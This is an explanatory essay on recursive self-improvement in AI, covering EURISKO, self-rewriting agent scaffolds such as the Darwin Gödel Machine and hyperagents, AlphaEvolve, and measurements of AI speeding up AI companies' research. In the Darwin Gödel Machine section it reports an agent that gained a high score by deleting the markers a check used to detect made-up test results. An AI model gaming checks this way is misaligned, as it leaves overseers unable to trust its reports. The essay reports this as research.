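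According to Lenat's 1983 paper, AM defined each concept with a short program in Lisp, a language well suited to mathematics, so a small change often produced another meaningful concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer changes produced a meaningful concept. Heuristics were long from the start. Some had conditions or actions that filled more than a page of Lisp, and changing them nearly always produced something useless or worse.

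Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic among many specialised slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Changes began to produce useful heuristics again. The program also created new kinds of slot itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. Ken Haase, who wrote a new version of EURISKO at MIT, similarly concluded in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that discovery requires a close fit between the form of a representation and its meaning.

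In the simple model, this explanation concerns *a*. Discoveries add longer, more complicated material in which useful changes are rarer, so progress slows unless the representation also improves. Rewriting the heuristics made *b* positive, but apparently not enough to compensate. Lenat counted the new heuristics but did not report whether they arrived faster as they accumulated, so we cannot estimate either exponent. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich similarly called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to learn why it succeeded and failed.

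Lenat later put more emphasis on missing knowledge. He wrote that "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows" (Lenat 1995), so a program that knows very little can learn very little. He had concluded that people would first have to enter about a million statements of common sense by hand, and he worked on this project, Cyc, for the rest of his life. Cyc led to useful commercial systems, but four decades of work did not produce the general intelligence he wanted, so a shortage of common sense was probably not the only obstacle.

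In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He thought it stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. This describes the problem more than it explains it, and Lenat's account of representation is more specific. But the bugs in the control loop support Yudkowsky's earlier claim that deeper levels of a mind take more intelligence to improve, since EURISKO had access to its deepest level but lacked the programming ability to make use of it.

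All these explanations suggest that EURISKO reached a limit, but it may not have been a hard limit. Lenat was still reporting growing success in 1983, and he soon moved on to Cyc. EURISKO is therefore good evidence that a program can rewrite its own improver without runaway improvement, but weaker evidence about how far EURISKO itself could have improved.

### How much was Lenat's work

Critics of Yudkowsky's account say that he exaggerated the *Traveller* victories, because the rules happened to reward an odd strategy that at least one human player also found. Lenat's own paper supports them, since it says that a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981. Housman's *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), a draft found among Lenat's files, says that armoured "Rocks" with nuclear missiles had won the previous year's tournaments. Some of those players may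 have copied EURISKO, but the runner-up in July 1981 could hardly have.

Lenat also did much of the work. After every twelve hours or so of computing, he deleted bad heuristics and rewarded good ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%, and said neither could have won alone.

Lenat made an especially important contribution when, according to the 1982 article, he noticed one morning that a tiny, agile ship had survived a simulated battle because nothing could hit it. The program had not fully recognized the significance of this, and Lenat made sure that the final fleet included such a ship. In the last round of the tournament, he pointed out that this ship could hold off the enemy while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, and his opponent surrendered. The 1983 paper describes the same discovery without mentioning who made it.

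If Lenat chose which rules to keep, he was part of the improver, so some of EURISKO's progress was weak self-improvement. This makes it harder to tell how much the program's changes to its own heuristics achieved.

In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls asking Lenat, who was telling him about AM's theorems in the early 1980s, what he had put in and what he had got out. For decades, outsiders could not check this for EURISKO because Lenat kept the source code private, and he later said he had no copy.

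In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, a programmer found the code in an online archive of old Stanford files. Lenat's files had been behind a password while he was alive. White_Flame describes the search in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* and reports that another user, seveno4, later ran EURISKO "with almost no changes". In notes titled *EURISKO*, seveno4 explains how to compile and start the program on a modern system but does not report any discoveries.

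The recovery shows that EURISKO was a real program and still runs, but it does not confirm that the program could win a tournament or design a chip without Lenat's help. The files may also lack much of what the program had learned, because Lenat worked for years from a saved copy of its memory at Xerox, and a former colleague believes that copy is lost. A better test would be to run the recovered program for a long time without anyone deleting or rewarding its rules, and measure whether it found useful new heuristics faster as it accumulated more of them.

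## Agents that rewrite their own code around a fixed model

A modern AI agent consists of a language model and the code around it, called a scaffold or harness. The model's abilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. The scaffold runs the model's tools, stores its notes and controls when the agent stops. Training a large model costs many millions of dollars, but a scaffold may be only a few thousand lines of Python, and language models write Python well. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that rewrite their own scaffolds.

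Most of these agents follow the same loop. The agent reads its own code and a record of its failures, then proposes and makes a change. A set of tests scores the new version, and versions that do well make the next changes. The model's weights stay frozen throughout.

In Yudkowsky's terms, the scaffold belongs to both the content base and the improver, as EURISKO's heuristics did. Most of the thinking happens in the model, which is the part of the improver that stays constant. This is much like Baum's picture of culture, in which better methods pass between people whose brains stay the same, except that a new scaffold takes effect at once, without teaching.

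Eric Zelikman and three colleagues described an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in 2023. They began with a short program, called an improver, that took another program and a way to score it, used a language model to generate several better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. The team then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each version by how well it improved other programs. With GPT-4, the improvers got better over several rounds, and the final one also beat the original on five tasks that had not been used to develop it. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improvers got worse, so whether one improvement led to another depended on the fixed model. The team did not consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the model stayed the same.

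### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible for a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

Their first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or replace only whole files. Each round of self-modification had four steps:

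1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it passes this first stage. The most promising children go on to a total of 200. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

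An agent is more likely to become a parent if it scores well and has few working children. If it solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* such children, its chance is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half of its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, almost the same as the 0.047 given to an agent that solves only a fifth but has no children. The system therefore keeps returning to versions with mediocre scores, and some of them turn out to be useful. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

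After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and $22,000, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects. The first agent had solved 20%. In a separate run, the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents made sensible changes that a human engineer might have made. They gave themselves tools for viewing particular lines and replacing specific text, and began to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

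### How much came from a better improver

These gains do not by themselves show that the improver got better, since an agent that never changed could also try 80 modifications and build on the useful ones. To test whether the improver got better, Zhang and colleagues ran a control in which the first agent made every modification, including those to later versions. Other controls changed how the system used its archive.

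| Run | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The run in which the first agent made every change is a weakly self-improving process, because its improver stayed constant. It still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system, though its gains tapered off early. Better improvers can therefore account for at most 11 points of the full system's gain on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. The archive was more important, since the system made little or no progress without it.

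The later agents seem to have been better at modifying code. In the full system, 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change. Luck probably does not explain the difference in scores, because three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

But the comparison is biased towards self-modification, because the runs had the same number of rounds but different budgets. The full run on SWE-bench cost about twice as much as the control. Some of the extra money went on the better agents, which took more tests and tended to use the model more heavily. Much of the improver also stayed fixed in the full system. The agents could not change the archive, the formula for choosing parents or the prompt that told o1 how to suggest improvements.

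On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet erased nearly all of the best agent's advantage. With the new model, the original agent solved 32.0% of the full set and the best agent solved 33.3%. The original agent's score was slightly higher than the best agent's had been with o3-mini after 80 rounds of self-modification. On SWE-bench, the best agent kept a large advantage when the model changed. Moving to Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the original agent at 19.0% but raised the best one to 59.5%. A good scaffold probably lets a model use abilities it already has, which helps a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

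High scores can also mislead. In a side experiment, the team asked the system to stop its agents from making up results for tests they had never run. One version got a high score by removing the markers the team's check used to detect this, as one of EURISKO's heuristics had gained credit for other rules' discoveries.

### Successors that measure the ability to improve

Later systems mostly changed how the search chooses and combines agents. An agent with a high score may have poor descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine of late 2025 rates each agent by the results of its whole line of descendants (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from different lineages approached the same task and uses the comparison to guide the next change, a little as sex lets selection combine mutations from different parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic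 Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, which shortens the generation time by altering its own tools while it works on a task.

Better ways of choosing parents can raise scores without making any agent better at improving agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures that ability separately from task scores. The earlier Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at reprogramming itself. This is reasonable because both are programming, but getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent edit its code. A hyperagent is therefore a single program containing a task agent, which attempts the tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself.

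The team ran each experiment five times and reported medians. Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on programming, and much better than a version with a fixed meta agent on two other tasks. Their score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 0.71, while the version with a fixed meta agent stayed at 0. Their score for designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot reached 0.372, compared with 0.213 for that version. The scores of 0 exaggerate the first difference, because the original agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format.

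The team defined *improvement@k* to measure how well a meta agent improves task agents. The meta agent stays fixed while producing up to *k* new task agents, and the measure is the gain in test score from the starting task agent to the best new one. They applied it, with *k* = 50, to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task none of the agents had seen. The "evolved" parts in the table came from the earlier runs on paper reviewing and robotics.

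| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.10 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.62 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, so skill at improving agents carried over. In the earlier runs, the meta agents had written code to track scores across versions and had begun to keep notes on what had worked. One note included a plan to correct a recent change that had made the agent accept 94% of papers. In the simple model, the carry-over is good evidence that *b* is above zero, although the original meta agent was a weak baseline that failed even to fix the format of the answers.

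The experiments did not show that such gains compound. In a longer test, the meta agents kept changing for 200 rounds. Hyperagents that started with the evolved parts reached 0.64, and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The inherited skill gave the first group a head start, but the second apparently learned enough to catch up. Both scored just below a human-designed grader's 0.67, so there may have been little room for a gap between them.

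The company Weco AI tried the loop on agents that do AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an outer agent rewrote the code of an inner one for eight days. Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites raised the best score, taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. The final inner agent divided its effort among five styles of solution. When one stopped producing gains, the agent could carry on from the best result in a different style. It also summarised its history instead of rereading all of it, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on some benchmarks. On four benchmarks not used to choose the rewrites, it matched or beat an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

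Despite the title, the main run was a weakly self-improving process, because the outer agent, which the engineers had built, never changed. The seven successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and show no sign of acceleration.

Srikanth and colleagues proposed an "ignition test" for strong self-improvement, in which a self-improved agent should take over the outer role of directing improvement only if it does so better than its predecessor. They had the inner agent from step 47 direct three runs of 50 steps and the engineers' agent direct three more, all starting from the same inner agent. Final scores averaged 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but the team called the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. The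 similar scores suggest that a machine-made improver could replace the human-made one without much loss.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which showed a clearer difference, though it also trains the model's weights and so goes beyond scaffolds. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports how the system's original improver compared with a revised one from the same starting point. In the second round, the revised improver gained 7.2 points and the original 4.9. Over five rounds, the revised improver gained 26.2 points and the original 20.7, not counting the resources used to revise the improver, and gains per round shrank in both cases. The improver got better, but not fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. In the simple model, *b* would be above zero and the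 total exponent below zero. However, benchmark points are an awkward scale for this because gains usually shrink as a score approaches its maximum.

All of these loops also need an easy way to tell whether a change has helped. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on answers that a machine could check automatically, for example by running a program's tests. Such loops are much rarer in fields like law and history, where experts have to judge the results.

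### Two meanings of "weak" and "strong"

Current writers disagree about whether these agents are weakly or strongly self-improving, partly because they use the words differently. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) distinguish "Weak RSI" (recursive self-improvement) from "Strong RSI", a scheme they credit to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They place virtually all current agents at the weak level.

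*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three levels: modification, "weak self-improvement" and "strong self-improvement". Only the strong level is recursive, so "weak recursive self-improvement" would be a contradiction in this scheme.

Yampolskiy uses "weak" for software that tunes itself without fundamentally changing its algorithm, and he expects it to run into diminishing returns quickly. His "strong" software gets better at improving itself, can replace its whole algorithm several times, and in theory escapes diminishing returns. Both terms differ from Yudkowsky's in 2002, which depend only on whether gains reach the improver. Yampolskiy's definition of "strong" includes a prediction about growth, and Yudkowsky's does not.

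The Darwin Gödel Machine is strongly self-improving in the 2002 sense, because each new scaffold helps to make the next. It is only weakly self-improving in the 2015 sense, because it never replaces its underlying model and nobody has shown that its gains avoid diminishing returns. The criterion in the 2026 paper on introspection is harder to apply, because it also depends on whether the improvement mechanism has improved. By that standard, the hyperagents have at least some claim to be strongly self-improving.

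Other surveys from 2026 use different criteria. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2026) has the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement. A system qualifies if it modifies itself, keeps the changes and uses the new version for later tasks and modifications, even if it gets no better at improving itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026) uses "persistent system adaptation" for merely keeping changes and reserves "recursive development" for systems that alter how they generate, evaluate or accept later changes.

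In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) focus more on the standard used to judge improvement than on the improver. They call improvement against a fixed outside standard "bounded self-refinement", whereas an open-ended process can also change the standard or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed were about bounded self-refinement. The distinction is useful for safety because a system that can rewrite its own standard may drift away from what its designers wanted. But it is little help in judging speed, since the improver may get better rapidly even when the standard is fixed.

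Liu and colleagues come closest to Yudkowsky's distinction. They list five things that a process can improve: an agent's output, its model, its scaffold, its environment and the improver. They define the improver as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)]

Here *X* is whatever the process is changing, *I* is the improver, Φ is the feedback it receives and *k* is the version number. In Yudkowsky's terms, the process is weak if *I* is the same in every round. Liu and colleagues add that a revised improver is not necessarily a better one. To test whether it is, researchers have to start the old and new improvers from the same system, give them equal resources and compare what they achieve. This comparison would turn Yudkowsky's ladder question into an experiment. Improvement@50 and the ignition test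 are early versions of such an experiment, though giving two improvers the same number of attempts does not guarantee that they use equal resources.

### AlphaEvolve and the model underneath

Rewriting a scaffold does not change the model, but an agent's discoveries can help train the next model. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini models to propose changes to programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve is mainly meant to improve other programs. Some of the programs it has improved help train Gemini, and Chen and colleagues cite it as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

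DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one important operation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The overall saving is much smaller, presumably because the operation takes up only about a twentieth of the training time. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, another common operation, by up to 32.5% and found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

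These discoveries create a partial feedback loop, because Gemini helps to find a faster way to train Gemini, and the next Gemini can then run AlphaEvolve. But the feedback is weak unless the saving makes the next model noticeably better at finding further savings. A 1% saving on a three-month training run is less than a day. If every new generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve it.

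DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of this loop takes months, whereas a scaffold can change several times a day. Faster matrix multiplication is only a small part of what makes a new model better than the last. The feedback would be much stronger if AI could also do the rest of the research.

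## AI companies automating their own research

An AI company is an improver made up of people, AI systems and computing power. It works on a content base of code, data and training methods, from which it builds each new model. Until recently people did nearly all of the thinking, so an AI company was much like a chip company, whose tools improve while its engineers' brains stay the same. Now the models do much of the work of building their successors. This loop also changes the models' weights, which stay fixed in the agents that rewrite their own scaffolds.

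### The stages of 2002

Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter lists stages by which the work of improving an AI might pass from its programmers to the AI:

1. The AI can do no more for its own code than an optimising compiler could.
2. The AI understands a handful of its components and can improve them, but this does not noticeably speed up the project.
3. The AI makes significant improvements and may have taken over much of the work, but progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity. Yudkowsky called this "strongly" programmer-dominated.
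4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time. This is "weakly" programmer-dominated.

In the obvious next stages, the AI would contribute as much as the programmers, and then more than them. Yudkowsky left these stages off the list, remarking that AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo.

He had a separate list of stages for whether one improvement leads to another. At the third stage, the AI always has plenty of small improvements to make, but only the programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement. At the fourth, some of the AI's own improvements also make it intelligent enough to do so. Beyond that is "open-ended self-improvement", which continues without any programmers.

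Yudkowsky imagined one AI that edits itself, whereas today's models help thousands of people train a different model. His two lists still separate things that are easy to confuse, since an AI could write all of a company's code and still depend on people for every idea that made the next model smarter.

### How much of the work AI does

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that Anthropic published on its own research and development (R&D). *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives similar figures for OpenAI, from a November 2026 report.

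| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI's share of approved code | low single digits (January 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Tasks of 2–4 hours that agents completed without human help | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Tasks of 4–8 hours that agents completed without human help | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

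The share of code is the easiest of these figures to measure but the hardest to interpret, because a company can approve a lot of code without getting much closer to a better model. The 26% figure is more informative because it covers R&D work in general, but it depends on what Anthropic counts as high-level supervision. OpenAI's rates cover only tasks that its researchers chose to give to agents, and the hours are estimates of how long a person would have needed. If researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the rates understate the improvement.

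The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that "humans are still central to AI development".

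An earlier report from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. This figure includes time agents spend on tasks they fail. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

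Spending has the same limitation. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report this had risen to $2,400. Emberson finds a similar rate of growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. These figures measure what goes into research, so if spending quadruples in two months, research has not necessarily become four times as productive.

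OpenAI's September report also sorted the agents' work into six kinds of research activity: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents were doing more of every kind than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text they produced. That fraction may understate their contribution to planning, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. These findings fit Yudkowsky's third stage well.

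There is also some evidence of the fourth stage. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Deciding what to try is much closer to the programmers' "creativity" than writing code is. But somebody had already chosen each task's goal, and choosing the goal is a large part of leading a research programme.

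### Whether progress has become faster

AI could do most of a company's work without speeding up its progress, for example if the remaining work took as long as before. As Anthropic observed in *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks measure how capable its models are but not how much they speed up AI development. Measuring the speedup requires comparing the pace of progress before and after the models began to help.

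Most measures of the pace did rise. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

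METR found an even larger change in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), it calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown. Nobody knows how much a given fall in loss adds to a model's ability to do research, so the result does not show that OpenAI's models were becoming intelligent seven times faster. The loss was also measured only on OpenAI's own code.

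Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company said in October that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and more investment by the organisation. But in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if the gains came after the October analysis, or if AI's help made up for research getting harder. The interview is weaker evidence because it did not include measurements like those from October.

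The most detailed study of one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

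This estimate rests largely on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the records had understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

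Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. Its public account was also more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

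METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to score. Some news reports left out this qualification, including AP's (2026) report that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

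### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Progress can speed up without any help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, when few models could complete a research task alone. The change roughly coincided with the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. People had found a better method, as one would expect to happen now and then in a weakly self-improving process. If they had found another in 2026, the resulting speed-up would have been hard to distinguish on a graph from one caused by AI.

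METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up at Anthropic. Its staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and much of the reasoning behind it is redacted. If the pace has doubled and the 80% figure is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

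In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and criticised its use of a staff survey to estimate how much faster researchers work with AI. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all of the research.

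Even an accurate survey would not show how much a given gain in staff productivity speeds up the whole company. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed with its Claude Mythos model, or about a 40-fold increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that everyone working five times as fast would probably be enough.

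The answer depends on how much of the research input is labour. Suppose labour makes up a third of a company's research input and computing power two-thirds. Doubling the total input through labour alone would then take eight times as much labour (2³). That figure is much closer to Redwood's guess than to Anthropic's. By August, Anthropic privately estimated its speed-up at nearly two, so either its models had become far more useful since the spring or its earlier estimate was too pessimistic.

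### Whether the returns are high enough

If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, gains in the content base are reaching the improver. The loop may still depend on the company hiring more people and buying more chips every year. It can continue without these additions only if each software improvement produces enough extra research to overcome the difficulty of the next one. If AI could do all the research and nothing else held it back, this would happen if the returns to research effort, *r*, were above 1.

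Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that *r* could be high enough. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured progress by how much less computing power a model needed to reach a given level of performance, and research effort by the number of papers published.

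Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, included values above and below it.

Papers are a crude measure of effort. They miss the staff who train models without publishing, as well as ideas from neighbouring fields. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", which owe a great deal to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked directly at what went into research at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled. In continuous growth rates these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. With two-thirds of the weight on computing and one-third on staff, research input grew at a rate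 of about 1.15, which gives

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

So the two methods give estimates on opposite sides of 1. OpenAI's figures also leave out research at universities and other companies that OpenAI drew on. If effort grew more slowly there than at OpenAI, the true *r* would be higher.

Chan and colleagues used the estimates from papers to work out how fast progress might become. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

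4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. The average λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Jones took λ to be at most 1. With the same *r* but a λ of 1, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. With λ at 1.40 but the slower starting rate in the OpenAI figures, where efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, it takes about 29 months. Neither change prevents the acceleration, but an *r* of 0.96 would, because each doubling would take slightly longer than the last.

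The calculation also starts at today's pace, although full automation might cause an immediate large jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models. They divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 that a model produced on a task lasting one working day. Their estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

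The estimates of *r* may also be wrong in ways that more data of the same kind would not correct. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help much more in large models than in small ones. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore have come from larger computers, which would make the estimates too high. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training. They also treat a more intelligent AI as equivalent to a larger number of less intelligent ones, which makes them too low if Tadepalli is right that numbers cannot make up for talent.

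Applying Jones's equation to automated AI research also means extrapolating far beyond the data that economists have used to test it, which usually come from economies where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill note that, under the equation, an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, although real researchers would have to wait for their experiments.

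### Labour and experiments

The wait for experiments depends on computing power, which a company cannot increase as quickly as it can copy an AI researcher. Even a very large number of AI researchers might achieve little if they all had to queue for the same computers, though they might manage with fewer experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company's use of computing per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. When σ is above 1, labour can largely replace computing, but when it is below 1, whichever input is scarcer eventually limits the pace of progress.

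Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed that if σ is above 1, software progress can explode with a fixed stock of computers as long as λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, it can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers, as in the simple model when *a* is above 1 and *b* is zero. Whitfill and Wu considered this fairly implausible.

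They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible answers.

| What researchers need besides labour | Estimate of σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | labour can largely replace it |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 (statistically no different from 0) | labour can hardly replace them at all |

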